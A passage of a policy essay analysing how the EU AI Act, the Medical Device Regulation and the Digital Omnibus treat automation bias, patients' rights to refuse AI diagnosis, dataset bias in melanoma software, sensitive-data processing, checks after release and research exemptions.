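Article 14 addresses only the danger of relying too much on a machine's output. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency, known as automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, but consider it too weak. The psychological research they review links automation bias to interface design, but also to tiredness, workload, training and time pressure. Article 14 puts the duty on the provider, who controls the interface, although the overseer's employer controls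 most of the other factors. They argue that deployers should share the duty, because Article 26 requires them to choose competent overseers and support them. Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that some providers will simply add a warning to the instructions. Such a warning may not help a radiologist who already knows about automation bias but has only three minutes to check each scan.

Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities could easily prove a breach. One mistaken decision rarely shows that the overseer relied too much on the machine, and repeating the situation as an experiment would be expensive. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could check, for instance, whether the time recorded for each decision suggests a lack of attention.

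It is often unclear what the unbiased decision would have been. They give the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the provider's threshold. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's figure.

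Some measures against automation bias can make overseers distrust good outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may tolerate this in order to keep humans in control of decisions. The 2022 study gives a reason to worry about that trade-off. Suppose a tool recommends 40 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 equally qualified women, and a manager then removes ten women from the list. The oversight has worked as Article 14 intends, since the manager understood the system and overrode it, but the manager's changes have introduced bias. An employer could detect this by comparing the tool's recommendations with the final decisions for each group. Article 14 does not require this comparison, although it would test the oversight more directly than asking whether the manager was aware of automation bias.

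### A right to refuse AI diagnosis

In 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, De Miguel Beriain considered a more radical protection. His single-author paper *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence?* replies to Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who had argued that patients should be able to refuse any involvement of AI in their diagnosis and treatment planning. He agrees that such a right should exist but does not accept that it rests on patients' rational interests, because somebody would then have to judge whether a patient's ideology or religion was rational. He bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead, so a patient who objects to machines on religious grounds has the same claim as one who objects because algorithms can be biased.

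He limits the right where respecting it would make a doctor cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment, would cost too much, or would deprive other patients of adequate care. These limits would probably apply more often as hospitals come to depend on AI. A clinic with enough radiologists can easily read one patient's scan without software, but one that has halved its radiology staff because software now does the first reading would have to take a doctor away from other patients. The right could then still exist but rarely apply. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* makes the related point that refusal means little without a reasonable alternative.

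The AI Act does not contain a right to refuse AI in medicine. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, neither EU nor Council of Europe law explicitly recognises a patient's right not to be subject to automated medical decisions. It is also unclear whether doctors must disclose every use of AI, and patients cannot refuse AI if they do not know it is being used.

Ploug and Holm (2022), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, later proposed a right that might cost less, under which patients could ask for a second opinion, possibly from another, independent AI system. They also prefer regulation based on rights to regulation based on risk, whereas de Miguel Beriain and his co-authors accept the risk-based approach and want to add rights to it. A second system could catch some errors at little expense, but two systems trained on the same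 data may well make the same mistake, and a second AI opinion would not help a patient who objects to AI itself.

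## Medical AI, bias and research

Patients who accept an AI diagnosis depend on the checks the software passed before it reached their doctor. Most diagnostic software must comply with both the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the AI Act, because the rule that puts it in a higher risk class under the MDR also makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

### How medical software becomes high-risk

Rule 11 of the MDR classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is in class IIb if such a decision could lead to an operation or a serious decline in someone's health, and in class III if it could lead to death or irreversible decline. Other medical software, such as an app that calculates fertile days for couples hoping to conceive, is usually in class I.

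A notified body has to assess software in class IIa or above, which triggers Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Niemiec, Davis and Hauglid (2026) note in *Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias* that most medical AI systems now available need outside assessment and so count as high-risk.

The MDR deals with bias only implicitly, through its general requirements for safety and performance, while Article 10 of the AI Act deals with it explicitly. Providers must examine their data for harmful bias, take appropriate measures against it, and use data that suit the patients and setting the system is intended for. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, which examined the 2021 proposal, found that the Act would make up for some of the MDR's shortcomings on bias but leave other issues uncovered. Article 10 does not ban biased systems, and Niemiec and colleagues think such a ban would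 be unrealistic. A provider of software that examines moles could even meet the data requirements by honestly declaring it suitable only for fair skin, which would leave patients with dark skin without it.

### Why approval before sale is not enough

Lazcoz and de Miguel argue in their 2025 *Bioethics* article that medical device law may be inadequate against bias, which can spread at any point in a system's life. They find the focus on reducing bias before sale "rather weak" and would have liked more ambitious controls on systems already in use.

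Their argument starts from stable products, which device law suited well. A notified body assesses one version of a product, using evidence from one set of patients. For a metal hip joint, this evidence stays relevant for years because the joint on sale is the same as the one studied. But AI software receives updates, and some systems keep learning from new cases. The patients can also change, when a hospital in another region buys the software or the local population shifts. Approval before sale therefore shows that a system worked well enough for the patients in the test, but not that it will treat later patients fairly.

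De Miguel gives the example of a system that learned mostly from people with very fair skin and works badly on darker skin. Suppose such a system finds 90% of melanomas on fair skin but only 60% on dark skin. The provider tests it on 200 melanomas, of which 10 are on dark skin. It can expect to find about 177 of them, or 88.5%, which looks good. A hospital then uses the same software on 200 melanomas, 40 of them on dark skin. The software finds about 168, or 84%. Because the overall rate has hardly fallen, a hospital that looks only at that rate may not notice that half of the 32 missed melanomas are on dark skin, although these patients make up a fifth of the total.

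The gap can also grow. If the software rates a melanoma on dark skin as harmless and the doctor agrees, the record will show a harmless mole. A later version trained on such records will learn to repeat the mistake. De Miguel Beriain and Mursuli Yanes warned of such a self-perpetuating cycle in 2023. Withdrawing the software may not end the cycle, because doctors can absorb its bias and repeat it on their own.

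The argument is less convincing as a description of current law. The MDR already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, and a notified body has to approve significant changes. The AI Act also applies data quality requirements to the data a system learns from while in use. A provider can freeze its software between updates, but this does not address changes in the patient population, and neither law expressly requires a provider to compare results for fair and dark skin after sale.

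### More data as a remedy

De Miguel does not rule out adding pictures of dark skin to correct the mole software, but he told the University of the Basque Country that "simply throwing more data at the problem" is reductionist, because it treats bias purely as a matter of code and data. Some biases come from elsewhere. If doctors tend to recognise melanoma late on dark skin, many pictures of early melanomas will be labelled "harmless", and adding thousands more with the same error would only reinforce it. *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* adds that communities that medical institutions have mistreated may not want to be in the datasets.

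More data also means more risk to privacy. Health data and data that reveal ethnic origin are among the "special categories" that the GDPR allows organisations to process only in exceptional cases. Article 10(5) of the Act as adopted in 2024 let providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI moved this power to a new Article 4a and kept its six conditions:

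- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- the provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation;
- only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the provider deletes the data after correcting the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first;
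- the provider records why it needed these data.

The European Health Data Space, which became law in 2025, opens a second, much larger source of health data. Most of its rules on reusing this data are due to apply from March 2029. Hospitals and other holders of health data will have to make records available for approved purposes, which include training and testing medical algorithms. A developer applies to a public body for a permit and then works on the records in a secure computing environment, normally without learning whose they are. Patients do not have to consent but can opt out. *The Role of Social Value in Data‐Intensive Health Research* describes this approach as part of a move towards generally lower standards of consent. If members of a minority opt out more often than others, the data will represent them less well.

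Lazcoz and de Miguel conclude that remedies for bias may differ greatly in their effects on privacy and discrimination. Under Article 4a, one provider keeps a limited set of data that outsiders cannot inspect. The Health Data Space exposes far more people's records to reuse, but a public body controls access.

The 2022 study for the European Parliamentary Research Service welcomed the power to use sensitive data to counter bias. This fitted its advice to tackle bias from the first stages of development, which is hard for developers who may not know which patients the system fails. De Miguel is more doubtful in the 2025 article. He gives the legislators credit for their safeguards on where and how developers process the data, but thinks they were less ambitious about who may verify that a developer has dealt with the bias, and at which stages of the system's life.

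Niemiec and colleagues found a conflict in the Act that supports this doubt. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities can ask to see a provider's datasets, but the provider must delete sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. Anyone assessing the system later may have to rely on the provider's account of how it made the correction.

However, nobody can measure bias against a group without data on that group, and this is the best reason to keep the power. If the test includes only ten melanomas on dark skin, the software that finds 60% of them in the long run still has about a one in six chance of finding eight or more, which would make it look almost as good on dark skin as on fair skin. With a hundred such melanomas, a result of 80% or more would be practically impossible. The condition of strict necessity can obstruct such testing, because a provider has to justify its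 use of sensitive data but may need those data to discover that there is a problem. Niemiec and colleagues point out that experts disagree about using such data routinely when nothing yet suggests a difference between groups.

This reply is stronger for testing than for training. A hundred well-documented cases can reveal the gap, but retraining to close it may take thousands of pictures. De Miguel's doubts about large-scale processing apply mainly to the retraining.

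The European Union widened the power in July 2026. Article 4a now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A hospital can now use sensitive data to check whether the mole software it bought works for its own patients. This permits more of the processing that de Miguel questions, but it also lets someone other than the provider check a system after release, as he wanted. Article 4a does not require the hospital to run this check, and does not allow it to pass the pictures on to the provider. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary, and the final text keeps this limit. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in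 July 2026.

### Checking systems after release

De Miguel suggests making validation compulsory after release as well as during development. Article 72 of the Act partly does this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. But providers are checking their own products, and they depend on hospitals for much of the information. The Commission was supposed to lay down a binding template for the monitoring plan. To give providers more flexibility, the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The change also makes it easier for providers to leave out results for separate groups of patients, which the Commission could counter by including such results in its template.

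He also proposes that new systems start in a single hospital and move to others once they have proved safe and effective, much as researchers first test new drugs on a small scale. This limits the number of patients a bad system can harm, but one hospital may be too small to reveal bias. A hospital that sees 50 melanomas a year, four of them on dark skin, would need 25 years to collect a hundred cases on dark skin. Several hospitals with different patients could collect enough cases much sooner, so the check for bias has to continue as the system spreads.

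The Act's regulatory sandboxes could host the early trials. A provider agrees a plan with the authorities and tests its system under supervision for a limited time, if necessary in real conditions. Each member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act first required. Because sandboxes are voluntary and cover only the time before sale, they cannot replace the compulsory checks after release that de Miguel has in mind.

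De Miguel wants ethics committees and the agencies that evaluate health technology to be more active. Ethics committees already review clinical studies of new devices, so they could ask before a study begins whether it includes enough patients with dark skin. Checking software for years afterwards would be new to them, and they would need technical staff and money.

His proposal to let outside groups, including civil society, validate systems in secure environments goes well beyond the Act. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents about a system, and since July 2026 they obtain them through the market surveillance authority. A patients' association has no such right and can only complain. The Health Data Space may help it in future, because any organisation can apply for a permit to test algorithms for an approved purpose. But a permit gives access to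 data, so the association would still need the provider's agreement to test the software.

### Research exemptions and hospital trials

The Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI systems "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, including work on commercial products, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, read this to mean the exemption for research and development ends once someone uses a system in a real environment with real data.

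| Use of the mole software | Exempt from the Act? |
|---|---|
| A university builds a version only to study how moles change | Yes, under Article 2(6) |
| The provider tests it on archived pictures before sale | Yes, under Article 2(8) |
| Before sale, it analyses new patients' moles but doctors do not see the results | Probably not, since the setting and the data are real |
| Before sale, doctors in one hospital use its results to treat patients | No, if the provider means to sell it |
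| A hospital tests a version that is already on sale | No |

The kind of hospital trial de Miguel Beriain proposes would normally fall outside both exemptions, because it prepares a system for wider use in care. A university hospital might still invoke Article 2(6) for a system it built and uses solely for a study, even if doctors see the results. Bizzaro and Napolitano criticise the exemptions as ambiguous and poorly suited to modern research, in which universities and companies often work together. The abstracts of de Miguel Beriain's 2023 and 2025 articles, and his university's account of the later one, do not mention the exemptions.

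A trial outside the exemptions can still go ahead before the system has passed its conformity assessment. Article 60 allows testing in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, under a plan approved by the market surveillance authority and normally with participants' informed consent. The test can last six months and may be extended by another six. Until July 2026, this route was open only to systems listed in Annex III. The Omnibus extended it to medical devices, which makes de Miguel's single-hospital trials easier to fit into the Act. The MDR's rules on clinical studies still apply.

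### Medical devices after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus left medical devices under the Act's high-risk rules but postponed these by a year, to 2 August 2028. Software already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of an unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities, which Niemiec and colleagues take to include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. So a private clinic could buy mole software in 2031 that has never had to meet Article 10. The 2025 article's argument exposes a weakness in this rule, which is that a change in the patients does not trigger the duty to comply, even if the software then misses many more melanomas.

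The Commission must also specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's requirements can be limited because product law already gives equivalent protection. Since the MDR deals with bias only implicitly, the Commission would find it hard to justify limiting Article 10 on this ground.

A proposed revision of the MDR could change much more by moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The Commission presented it in December 2025 to reduce the burden on manufacturers, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). *AI in Medicine*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, explains that devices would stay within the Act's scope but no longer have to meet its high-risk requirements, although the Commission could adopt specific rules for them later. For machinery, which the Omnibus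 has already moved to Section B, the Commission must have equivalent requirements in place by August 2028.

The industry association MedTech Europe reports that during the Omnibus negotiations Parliament wanted to build the AI requirements into product law, but the Council insisted on keeping both sets of rules. The change would give manufacturers a single procedure, but critics fear it would put patients at risk. The campaign group Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful obligations, and a review by van Kolfschooten and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion.

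The *Bioethics* article appeared before this proposal, but its argument counts against the proposal. If device law is poorly suited to dealing with bias, legislators should not rely on it without carrying over the Act's rules on data and on monitoring after sale. Unless the revision provides otherwise, developers would also lose Article 4a's permission to use sensitive data to correct bias in medical devices, because hardly any of the Act applies to Section B products under the current Article 2(2).

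Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Redacción Médica reported on 25 November, in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), that Parliament would vote in December. The Council must also agree before the law can change, so medical devices remain in Section A for now.
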